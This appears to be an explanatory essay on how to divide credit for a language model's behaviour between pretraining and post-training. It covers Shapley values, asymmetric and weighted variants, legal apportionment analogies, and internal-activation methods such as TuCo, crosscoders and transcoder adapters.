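The altered corpus accounts for 13% of the rise if it is the first alteration added and 77% if it is the last. This order refers to the comparison, not to training, since all four models went through both stages. An obvious compromise is to average the two figures.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the general version of this idea. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, the purpose was to define the payoff a player can expect in a cooperative game, in which groups of players earn something together. Let $v(S)$ be what the group $S$ can earn. Imagine the $n$ players joining one at a time, and write $B$ for the players who joined before player $i$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the amount that $i$ adds on joining, averaged over all $n!$ possible orders:

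$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\right].$$

There are only two orders for two stages, so the value for the corpus is

$$\phi_{\text{corpus}}=\tfrac12\left[(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01})\right]=(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+\tfrac12 I.$$

Each stage gets what it adds alone plus half the interaction. In the example, the corpus gets 9 + 21.6 = 30.6 points, or 45% of the rise, and post-training gets 15.9 + 21.6 = 37.5 points, or 55%.

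Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the Shapley value measures a person's impact better than the removal effect does. If two donors each pay half the cost of a project that needs full funding to achieve anything, each donor's removal effect is the whole project, so the two effects add up to twice what the donors achieved. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so removing either would not have prevented its invention, and both removal effects are zero. In both cases, the Shapley value gives each person half the credit.

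### Where the equal split comes from

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) state in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Nullity gives nothing to a player who never makes any difference. Linearity means that if two games are added together, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two. Symmetry gives equal shares to any two players who would add the same amount to every group of the other players.

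We can split the rise of 68.1 points into three games: one adds 9 points whenever the corpus is altered, one adds 15.9 whenever post-training is altered, and one adds the interaction of 43.2 only when both are. Linearity lets us divide each game's points separately and add up the results. Post-training makes no difference to the 9 points, so nullity and efficiency assign all of them to the corpus. By the same reasoning, post-training gets all of the 15.9. Neither stage produces any of the 43.2 points alone, and efficiency requires only that the two shares add up to 43.2. Symmetry determines how those points are divided, since any division of them would satisfy the other axioms.

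Symmetry is a reasonable default when the contributors don't differ in any relevant way. But it applies here only because we have agreed to consider nothing but the four rates. Post-training came later, may have cost less, and may have been done by another company that knew what the corpus contained. Anyone who thinks one of these facts matters has a reason to reject the equal split. Lewontin thought it absurd to divide the credit for a wall between a bricklayer and the man who mixes the mortar. The Shapley value gives each man half if neither could build any of the wall alone, but it would give the same answer for any two indispensable contributors.

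Linearity is easier to defend for behavior rates. A rate is an average over prompts, so linearity guarantees that dividing the credit for each prompt and then averaging gives the same result as dividing the overall rate. Linearity rules out an otherwise natural rule, splitting the interaction in proportion to what each stage adds alone, which would give the corpus 36% in the example. That proportion is undefined on a prompt where the behavior requires both alterations, because neither adds anything alone.

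The axioms also don't determine what to compare the model with. If the other corpus had a base rate of 8% instead of 1%, the altered corpus's Shapley share would be 6% instead of 45%.

### Putting pretraining first

Frye and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom. They wanted to explain a machine learning model's predictions by dividing the credit among its inputs, some of which cause others. Their asymmetric Shapley value gives each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights adding up to 1:

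$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\right],$$

where $B_\pi$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in that order. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To respect a known causal order, one puts all the weight on orders in which causes come before their effects.

One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Age, sex, race and native country had to come before characteristics they can influence, such as education and marital status, in the ordering. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict several later characteristics.

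If pretraining must come first, two stages have only one possible order. In the four-model example, the corpus then gets 13% and post-training gets 87%, the same split as measuring the model before and after each alteration. Frye and colleagues call this weighting "distal" because they intended it to favor root causes, but here it gives the earlier cause the smaller share because of the sign of the interaction. In the census data, sex and its consequences carried overlapping information, and whichever input comes first gets the credit for an overlap. The altered stages instead reinforce each other, and the extra effect appears only when the last one is in place, so the later stage gets the credit for it.

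Counting the earlier stage's contribution first gives a more sensible answer than the ordinary Shapley value when stages duplicate each other. If either midtraining or fine-tuning alone would have taught a model to answer questions, this rule gives midtraining all the credit, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally.

But the order of training is probably not the kind of order Frye and colleagues had in mind. They argued that if one input determines another, we may want to credit the cause and not the effect. A pretraining corpus doesn't usually determine the post-training recipe, because developers choose both. One exception is reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data, but a stage doesn't determine later ones just by coming first. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, can calculate asymmetric Shapley values, but the user has to supply the causal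 order.

"Last-click" attribution, a well-known rule in online advertising, assigns credit by order. If a customer sees a display ad, then clicks on a search ad and buys something, the search ad gets all the credit. Luo and colleagues point out that this ignores evidence that display ads make people respond more to later search ads. Crediting post-training with the entire interaction is a milder version of this rule, because pretraining still gets credit for what it would have added alone.

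### Smoking and asbestos

Luo and colleagues also reach a percentage split, but they start with the individual case. Their main example uses lung cancer risks from a Norwegian study: 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% for those with both. For a worker with both exposures who has developed lung cancer, the probability of necessity is 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. These figures can't serve as shares because they add up to 164%.

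Instead, Luo and colleagues ask how responsibility should be divided if we knew what would have happened to the worker under every combination of exposures. They divide it equally among the exposures that played an active part:

| The worker would have developed cancer | Share of such cases | Smoking | Asbestos | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 66.7–78.9% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
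| With either exposure | 0–12.2% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With smoking, whatever the asbestos exposure | 6.2–18.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With asbestos, whether or not the worker smoked | 0–12.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| In any case | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nobody can tell which row a particular worker belongs in, so they average over the rows. Writing $Y_{10}$ for the risk with smoking alone and $Y_{01}$ for the risk with asbestos alone, they get

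$$R_{\text{smoking}}=\frac{Y_{11}+Y_{10}-Y_{01}-Y_{00}}{2Y_{11}}=51.8\%,\qquad R_{\text{asbestos}}=\frac{Y_{11}+Y_{01}-Y_{10}-Y_{00}}{2Y_{11}}=45.6\%.$$

The remaining 2.7% is $Y_{00}/Y_{11}$, the background risk that neither exposure explains.

The results are exact even though the data give only ranges for most rows. The four risks leave open only how often smoking alone and asbestos alone would have affected the same people. If we assume one more case in the "either exposure" row, we must also add one to the "both exposures" row and take one from each of the rows with a single active cause. Smoking then gains two half cases and loses one whole case, so its average doesn't change.

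The numerator of the smoking formula, divided by 2, is the Shapley value:

$$\frac{Y_{11}+Y_{10}-Y_{01}-Y_{00}}{2}=\tfrac12\left[(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01})\right]=\phi_{\text{smoking}}.$$

Each responsibility is a Shapley value divided by the total risk, because the shares in each row of the table are the Shapley values for a worker of that kind, and by linearity their average is the Shapley value for the whole group. In the four-model example, the same formula makes the altered corpus responsible for 44.3% of the times the fourth model gives in, and the altered post-training for 54.3%. The other 1.4% would have happened anyway.

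Luo and colleagues' interpretation gives the Shapley value a clearer meaning than an average over imaginary orders, but it needs four assumptions. People with different exposures must be otherwise comparable, neither exposure may ever prevent a cancer, and neither may cause the other. The last assumption is the equal split itself, which they justify by "symmetry and fairness" and not by anything in the data. They also show what happens under other rules:

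| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| More responsibility for background factors | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| More responsibility for smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| More responsibility for the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

Either exposure can get the larger share, depending on the rule. The ranking can depend less on the rule when one cause is much stronger by itself. When Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to an invented 4%, asbestos got the larger share under all four rules, although its share still varied from 45% to about 87%.

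### Which assumptions hold for training

A crossed experiment makes the models comparable. It is less safe to assume that neither cause affects the other, because in reinforcement learning the training data depends on the base model. "The same post-training" could then mean the same procedure or the same data, and the rates in the table can differ depending on which is meant.

The assumption that neither cause ever prevents the outcome fails in some experiments. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AI chose the aligned answer 90.8% of the time before post-training but only 86.8% after it, so post-training must have turned some aligned answers into misaligned ones. Luo and colleagues' formula still assigns 33% of the credit for the aligned answers to the documents, 3% to post-training and 64% to the background. But these figures are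 no longer averages of fair shares, because the formula's table has no row for cases in which one cause cancels another's effect.

### Negative shares

In the same experiment, the misalignment rate was 44.7% with neither the added documents nor post-training, 9.2% with only the documents, 34.9% with only post-training and 13.2% with both. Post-training therefore lowered the rate by 9.8 points without the documents but raised it by 4.0 points with them. When an effect changes sign like this, percentage shares can be negative or exceed 100%. If the documents are counted first, they get 113% of the total improvement of 31.5 points, and post-training gets −13%.

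In the order of training, the documents come first and lower the rate by 35.5 points, and post-training then raises it by 4.0. The documents therefore get 113% of the improvement and post-training gets −13%. If post-training comes first in the comparison, it lowers the rate by 9.8 points and gets 31%, and the documents get 69%. Tice and colleagues also tested the post-trained models with three system prompts, which give these shares for post-training:

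| System prompt | Post-training last | Post-training first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13% | 31% | 9% |
| "You are an AI assistant." | −10% | 11% | 1% |
| "You are a helpful AI assistant." | −16% | 14% | −1% |
| "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant." | 0% | 32% | 16% |

A negative share means that the stage moved the behavior in the opposite direction from the overall change, given what was already in place. A share above 100% means that one stage improved the behavior by more than the overall change and another undid part of that improvement, just as one division of a company can earn 113% of its profit while another makes a loss. The figures are correct as accounting, but they aren't parts of a whole. The −13% share also doesn't mean that this post-training is bad for models in general, since it made the model without the added documents less misaligned.

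The Shapley value usually hides the change of sign. Its 9% is the average of 31% and −13%, and neither order gives anything close to it. From the 1% share with the prompt "You are an AI assistant," a reader could easily conclude that post-training hardly mattered. That share comes from an improvement of 3.7 points for one corpus and a deterioration of 3.2 for the other, which nearly cancel out. Both effects happen to be small here, but effects of 37 and −32 points would cancel out in the same way.

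The choice of scale also matters. Without a system prompt, post-training changes the log-odds of a misaligned answer by −0.41 for the model without the documents and by +0.41 for the model with them, so its Shapley share in log-odds is about 0% instead of 9%. In the four-model example, the two scales happen to give the corpus similar shares, 44% and 45%, but the stages are additive only in log-odds, where the corpus gets 44% in either order. If someone has a good reason to measure a behavior in log-odds and has shown that the stages are additive there, the percentage no longer depends on how they divide an interaction, though it still depends on the comparison condition.

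### Why pretraining gets at least half

The comparisons so far have been between versions of a stage or, for post-training, between doing it and skipping it. People who say that a skill comes "mostly from pretraining" are often comparing pretraining with no pretraining at all, and under that comparison the Shapley value favors pretraining before anyone has measured anything.

Let $b$ be the base model's success rate on some task and $f$ the finished model's. An untrained network scores zero. Suppose that post-training an untrained network also yields zero, because the network never learns enough language to attempt the task. Pretraining adds $b$ if it comes first and $f$ if it comes last, so its share is

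$$\frac{\tfrac12(b+f)}{f}=\frac{f+b}{2f}=\frac12+\frac{b}{2f}.$$

Because the success rate $b$ can't be negative, post-training's share, $\tfrac12-b/2f$, is at most 50%, which leaves at least 50% for pretraining, whatever the task and however much the model improves.

For example, pretraining gets 50% of the credit even for a tool-calling syntax that the model first encounters in post-training. That figure is defensible as a statement about necessary conditions, but it doesn't show where the syntax came from.

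For the two coding agents that Qin and colleagues tested before and after post-training, the formula gives

$$\frac{49.4+34.2}{2\times49.4}=85\%\quad\text{(Qwen)},\qquad\frac{74.0+37.7}{2\times74.0}=75\%\quad\text{(MiMo)}.$$

In each of these figures, 50 points come from the assumption that post-training alone would achieve nothing. Only the other 35 and 25 points depend on the test results, and those results depend heavily on how the base models were tested. When Qin and colleagues required everything to be in JSON, the Qwen base model solved 4.3% of a sample of 100 tasks and the MiMo base model solved 14.7%. With these scores, pretraining's shares would be 54% for Qwen and 60% for MiMo, so pretraining would get more of the credit for MiMo than for Qwen instead of less.

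The result changes if post-training can achieve something by itself. If it brings an untrained network to a score of $u$, pretraining's share becomes

$$\frac{f+b-u}{2f},$$

which is below half whenever $u$ is greater than $b$. Hassid and colleagues' small mathematics model is such a case. It scored 90.1% on MATH-500 after both stages, 2.4% after pretraining alone and between 70% and 75% after fine-tuning alone. Pretraining's Shapley share is therefore only 10 to 12%.

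The guarantee of at least half also depends on treating post-training as a single stage. Suppose that a behavior appears only if a model has gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets 50% of the credit if the last three count as one stage, but 25% if they count separately, because all four are equally indispensable. Sempere gives a similar example in which a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations, which the government carries out. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies.

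Drawing the boundaries between stages differently doesn't change the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of stages also affects how to interpret their estimates of removal effects. But their score for a stage is a sum over its individual updates and leaves out interactions, so splitting one stage into three doesn't take credit away from the others.

### What an agreed rule can settle

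An agreed rule is useful for practical problems that require shares adding up to 100%. Compensation is the clearest example, because the victim should receive the full amount once. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to compensation cases, including those where one person causes an injury and another makes it worse.

Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of $60,000, and a surgeon's mistake then adds $40,000. The mistake would not have happened without the accident, so the Shapley value divides the $40,000 equally, and the driver pays $80,000 and the surgeon $20,000. The coding agents example has the same structure, with pretraining in the place of the driver. Whoever acts first pays at least half the total, because the later harm depends on the earlier one but not the reverse.

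Equal division may seem unfair if the surgeon was drunk and the driver was only slightly careless. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a set of American legal guidelines, therefore recommends dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this corresponds to a weighted Shapley value, which divides each joint amount in proportion to weights instead of equally. Suppose one company released the fourth model's base model, another did the post-training, and a court must divide the cost of the extra occasions on which the model gives in. If the court finds the post-training company three times as much at fault as the other, that company bears three quarters of the interaction, and its share of the rise becomes 71% instead of 55%. The weights come from a judgment about the companies' conduct, so further tests of the models could not supply them.

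Courts sometimes use a rule that ignores shares. Luo and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which asbestos at work had raised the risk of a fatal cancer by only about 18%. The UK Supreme Court still placed full responsibility on the workplace exposure because it had materially increased the risk.

Using removal effects to set budgets and bonuses can also cause problems. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors can each fund a separate project worth 10 units or jointly fund one worth 15. If each looks only at the removal effect and expects the other to join, the joint project seems better, because each can claim all 15 units. But the separate projects would produce 20 in total. With Shapley values, each donor would get 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects. A company that rewarded its pretraining and post-training teams by removal effects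 could similarly pay both teams in full for the same improvement.

For deciding how to change a model, a share is much less useful, because very different situations can produce the same one. In each of these three invented cases, both stages have a Shapley share of 50%:

| Neither stage altered | Only the corpus | Only post-training | Both | Effect of restoring the ordinary corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
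| 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | Falls by 60 points |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 60% | Falls by 30 points |
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% | No change |

A developer who knows only that half of the behavior comes from the corpus can't tell whether replacing the corpus would eliminate the behavior, halve it or leave it as it was. The four rates show which would happen, and anyone who has calculated the Shapley value already has them.

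## Dividing the computation inside one model

Every measure so far compares models that were trained differently. Researchers can also take one finished model, record the numbers it computes while answering a prompt, and ask how much of that activity came from each training stage. This would give a percentage for a single response without the need to train more models. Whether that percentage would be meaningful depends on a condition Sober set out for causes in general.

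### Contribution and difference

Sober gives the example of a particle acted on by gravity and electricity, where how much gravity contributed to the total force is a separate question from how much difference it made. We can work out gravity's contribution from this particle alone, because neither force depends on the other and the two add up to the total. To work out how much difference gravity made, we have to compare the particle either with the same particle without gravity or with other particles, as we do when we calculate a share of variance.

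Genes affect a person's height but, as Lewontin argued, they don't contribute a specific number of inches to it. Sober imagines a world in which genes and environment each supply "height particles" and a person's height is the number of particles received. In that world, we could count how many particles came from each source.

Physical causes can fail the test too. A cannonball's range depends on the barrel's angle, $\theta$, and on the powder, which sets the ball's initial speed, $v$. Ignoring air resistance, the range over level ground is $v^2\sin(2\theta)/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Raising the barrel from 15 to 45 degrees doubles the range, and so does doubling the energy the powder gives the ball. Both differences are well defined, but neither the angle nor the powder supplies its own number of meters. Causes have separate contributions only if each supplies an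 amount of the same thing and the amounts add up to the effect.

The effects of training stages seem to depend on each other rather than simply add up. But a language model's internal activations do add up, so they could serve as a common unit for dividing credit between the stages.

### Splitting the hidden state

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads the current states and adds its output to them. If $x_l$ is the state before layer $l$ and $f(x_l)$ is that layer's output, then

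$$x_{l+1}=x_l+f(x_l).$$

After the last layer, the network converts the last token's state into probabilities for the next token. Networks built this way are called residual networks.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, use this structure to define a Tuning Contribution for each prompt. Their method needs both the base model and the finished one, and it treats all of post-training as "fine-tuning". They run the prompt through the finished model, and at each layer they also give the current state to the base model's version of that layer. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, and whatever else the finished model's layer added is the fine-tuning part:

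$$P_l=f_{\text{base}}(x_l),\qquad F_l=f_{\text{tuned}}(x_l)-f_{\text{base}}(x_l).$$

They then add up each part over all the layers, keeping only the values for the last token. Writing $P$ and $F$ for the two totals and $\|\cdot\|$ for the sum of a list's absolute values, they define

$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\|F\|}{\|P\|+\|F\|}.$$

The calculation takes about as much compute as running the prompt twice. The result is always between 0 and 1, and the public summary of *TuCo* calls it "a simple percentage" of how much the instruction data shaped the response.

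The final state is exactly $x_0+P+F$, where $x_0$ is the state before the first layer. This holds for any residual network, because the method subtracts the base layer's output from one part and adds it to the other. It would also hold if the "base" were an unrelated network of the same dimensions, so the exact sum doesn't show that the two training stages produced the two parts.

Nuti and colleagues make a better argument, which supposes that fine-tuning leaves all of the base model's circuits (groups of connected components that do a particular job) in place and adds new ones. Then $P_l$ is exactly the old circuits' output and $F_l$ is the new circuits' output, even if nobody knows what the circuits are. But fine-tuning can weaken an old circuit. If it cuts a circuit's output from 10 to 5, the method records 10 for pretraining and −5 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's share is then 33%, although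 it added no new circuits.

### What the share responds to

As a first check, Nuti and colleagues compared chats written for training assistants with excerpts of web text. If fine-tuning mainly affects how a model handles conversations, fine-tuning's share should be higher on the chats. A randomly chosen chat had a higher share than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time for eight of the nine models, and 63% of the time for the ninth. This figure would be 50% if the share were unrelated to the kind of text. The share was also usually lower on prompts where a model's safety training failed.

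They then multiplied the fine-tuning part at every layer by a factor $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 1.25, where 1 leaves the finished model unchanged. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a factor of 1.25 raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. For each of 23 sets of questions about politics, religion, morality and personality, they chose the factor that produced the most agreement and tested it on other questions from the set. Average agreement rose by 1.6 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. Choosing the factor that produced the least agreement lowered the average by 2.8 to 25.2 points.

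The same procedure significantly improved scores on 71% of the tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, although two of the nine models gained almost nothing on average. These experiments show that the fine-tuning part affects behavior. Because they change that part and observe the result, they measure, in Sober's terms, the difference it makes. They don't show that a larger part makes a larger difference.

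### How a 5% share can change the answer

A training stage can contribute a small share of the computation and still have a large effect on behavior. In a simplified case, the final state consists of two numbers. The first is irrelevant to the question being asked, and the second is the log-odds that the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In the four-model example, the altered corpus gives log-odds of −2.2, and the altered post-training adds 3. If the pretraining part is $(54.8,-2.2)$, with a size of 57, and the fine-tuning part is $(0,3)$, with a size of 3, then fine-tuning's share is 3/60, or 5%. Yet fine-tuning raises the probability of giving in from 10% to 69.1%, which reverses the model's preferred answer.

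| Pretraining part | Fine-tuning part | Fine-tuning's share | Probability of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (54.8, −2.2) | (0, 3) | 5% | 10% → 69.1% |
| (52.4, −4.6) | (0, 3) | 5% | 1% → 16.9% |
| (54.8, −2.2) | (3, 0) | 5% | 10% → 10% |
| (54.8, −2.2) | (57, 0) | 50% | 10% → 10% |

The first three rows have the same share but three different effects, while the last has a share ten times as large and no effect. This answer depends on how far the fine-tuning part moves the second number, but that number has no special weight in the share.

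In one reinforcement learning experiment, a small addition to a model had a large effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) kept all the parameters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fixed and trained only one list of numbers, which they added to the output of the last layer. On six mathematics tests, this closed more than half of the gap in average accuracy between the base model and a version with all its parameters trained. The added numbers mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the trained list. In a Llama model, a last-layer addition closed only a modest part of the gap.

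This result also points to a problem with measuring one token at a time. Once the answer begins with "To", the base model may continue it much as the finished model would. Fine-tuning's share could then be small for every later token, even though the whole answer depended on fine-tuning's effect on the first token.

### Parts that depend on each other

A pretraining part depends on fine-tuning, because the method calculates it from states that fine-tuning has already changed. The gravitational force on a particle, by contrast, is the same whatever the particle's charge. In an invented three-layer network, for example, the hidden state starts at $(0,0)$, where the first number is a signal that a request is harmful and the second is the log-odds of refusing it.

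| | Base layer adds | Tuned layer adds | Pretraining part | Fine-tuning part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 2 | Ten times the signal, to the log-odds | The same | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Layer 3 | Nothing | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Total | | | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |

Fine-tuning raises the network's refusal rate from 50% to more than 99.99% by adding a signal in the first layer, which the second layer responds to and the third layer removes. The method still gives fine-tuning a 0% share, because the signal's addition and removal cancel out, and the method counts the second layer's response as pretraining.

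Nuti and colleagues construct a case with the opposite result. In the base model, the first layer adds a list of numbers $h$ and the second adds a copy of whatever state it receives, so the final state is $2h$. In the finished model, the first layer adds $2h$ and the second adds nothing, which also gives $2h$. But the method runs the base model's second layer on the finished model's state, $2h$, so that layer outputs $2h$ instead of $h$. The pretraining part is therefore $h+2h=3h$, and the fine-tuning part is $2h-3h=-h$. Fine-tuning gets a 25% share even though it didn't change the prediction.

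They regard this sensitivity as an advantage because fine-tuning can change the internal computation without changing the next token, and those changes may matter for later tokens. They found something similar in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 when they gave it lists of harmless questions, each followed by the answer "No", and then another harmless question. As the lists grew longer, fine-tuning's share at first rose while the base and finished models' final states became more alike. This supports using the share to measure internal activity, but it is also evidence that the share can rise while fine-tuning's effect on the output shrinks.

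Comparing the two stages' contributions also requires a measure of size that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Engineers can rotate the coordinates of a transformer's hidden state and adjust the parameters to match, leaving every output unchanged. Suppose the pretraining part is $(10,0)$, the fine-tuning part is $(5,5)$, and size is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Each part then has a size of 10, so fine-tuning's share is 50%. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the sizes are about 14.1 and 7.1, and fine-tuning's share is 33%. Measuring size by geometric length would avoid this problem, but not the others.

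### The bound on final states

The best reply to these objections is that the two parts are related to the output by a theorem. Nuti and colleagues calculate the fine-tuning share of the running totals after each layer and call the largest value $\beta$. They then prove that

$$\|x_L^{\text{tuned}}-x_L^{\text{base}}\|\le L\,M\,(1+B)^L\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ is the largest possible size of a base layer's output and $B$ limits how much that output can change for each unit of change in its input. If fine-tuning's share of the running totals stays close enough to zero, the two models must finish in nearly the same state.

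The theorem rules out a large difference between the final states when $\beta$ is small enough, but in practice $\beta$ may need to be very small. For a network with 32 layers, the factor $(1+B)^L$ is about 21 when $B$ is 0.1 and about 4.3 billion when $B$ is 1. With a $\beta$ of 5% and a $B$ of 0.1, the bound is about 1.1 times $LM$, where $LM$ is an upper limit on the combined size of all the base layers' outputs.

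The bound also uses $\beta$, the maximum share after any layer, whereas the reported share is the value after the last layer. In the three-layer example, the reported share is 0%, but $\beta$ is 100% because only fine-tuning had changed anything after the first layer. This makes the bound infinite. Nuti and colleagues chose the final value so that the shares for pretraining and fine-tuning would add up to 100%, which the maximum doesn't ensure. They also used only the last token. Even a bound based on the reported share would limit only the distance between states, and in the two-number example a distance of 3 was enough to reverse the answer.

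Hidden states therefore only partly meet Sober's condition. The amounts add up to the final state, but the behavior depends on how the network processes that state, and neither stage's amount can be calculated independently of the other. A share of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the response came from fine-tuning. The share is still useful for comparing prompts given to the same model, for example to find inputs on which fine-tuning changes the computation unusually little.

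### Scoring the parts by their effects

Other researchers split the differences between a base model and its finished version into parts and measure how each part affects the output. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied a crosscoder, a tool that describes two models' activations with one shared list of concepts, to the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To test a set of concepts, they added the chat model's version of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own.

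The full set of concepts closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens examined. Among the concepts that seemed most specific to the chat model, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap on those early tokens and the less specific half closed 6%, although dividing credit by the number of concepts would have given the two halves equal shares.

These percentages are not shares of a whole either. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to describe closed slightly more of the gap than the part it described, so the two figures add up to more than 118%. This may be partly because Minder and colleagues measured the gap by KL divergence, which for small differences grows roughly with the square of the distance. Moving halfway toward the chat model would then close 75% of the gap, so the figures for two such halves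 would add up to 150%.

Even deciding which stage a concept came from can be difficult. Minder and colleagues found that the standard way of training crosscoders made many concepts look unique to the chat model when the base model had them too. A different training method largely fixed this, but they couldn't tell whether a concept that still looked unique to the chat model was new or an old one that had begun to respond to different text.

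In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) split the computation much as Nuti and colleagues do, but only in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. They kept the base model's MLP and trained a small network beside it to reproduce what fine-tuning had changed. This network has about 229,000 features, which researchers can remove one by one. The paper studies a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that was fine-tuned to reason at length and often interrupts its reasoning with the word "wait".

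Removing 5,623 features, about 2.5% of the total, reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses, without changing accuracy on three of four tests. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect, so a count of features would be a poor guide to how much fine-tuning contributed to the hesitation.

One group of the 5,623 features promotes words such as "wait", and the other responds to the formatting around the user's message. Hu and colleagues also added the features to a model that had the base MLPs but was otherwise fine-tuned. The first group alone produced 1.5 occurrences of "wait" per thousand tokens and the second 0.2, while both together produced 5.5. At least 3.8 of the 5.5 were therefore due to the interaction between the groups. The first group also took most of its input from the base model's own representations,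 so the hesitation depended on both training stages even though fine-tuning had supplied the features that triggered it.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a more direct test of this dependence. The researchers found a direction in a base model's activations associated with backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning to try another. Pushing activations in that direction made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, so the base model had the representation but did not use it to backtrack. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which the base model already contains the mechanisms for particular kinds of reasoning and later training teaches the model when to activate them.

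For refusals, the division seems to be reversed. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the direction associated with refusing differed between them. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the post-trained one. Apparently, the base model could already act on a signal to refuse, and post-training supplied a better one. Post-training changed how the models represented truth much less. The direction that separated true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same, and the places where Llama 3.1 8B stored facts had correlations of at least 0.98 between the two versions on seven sets of statements.
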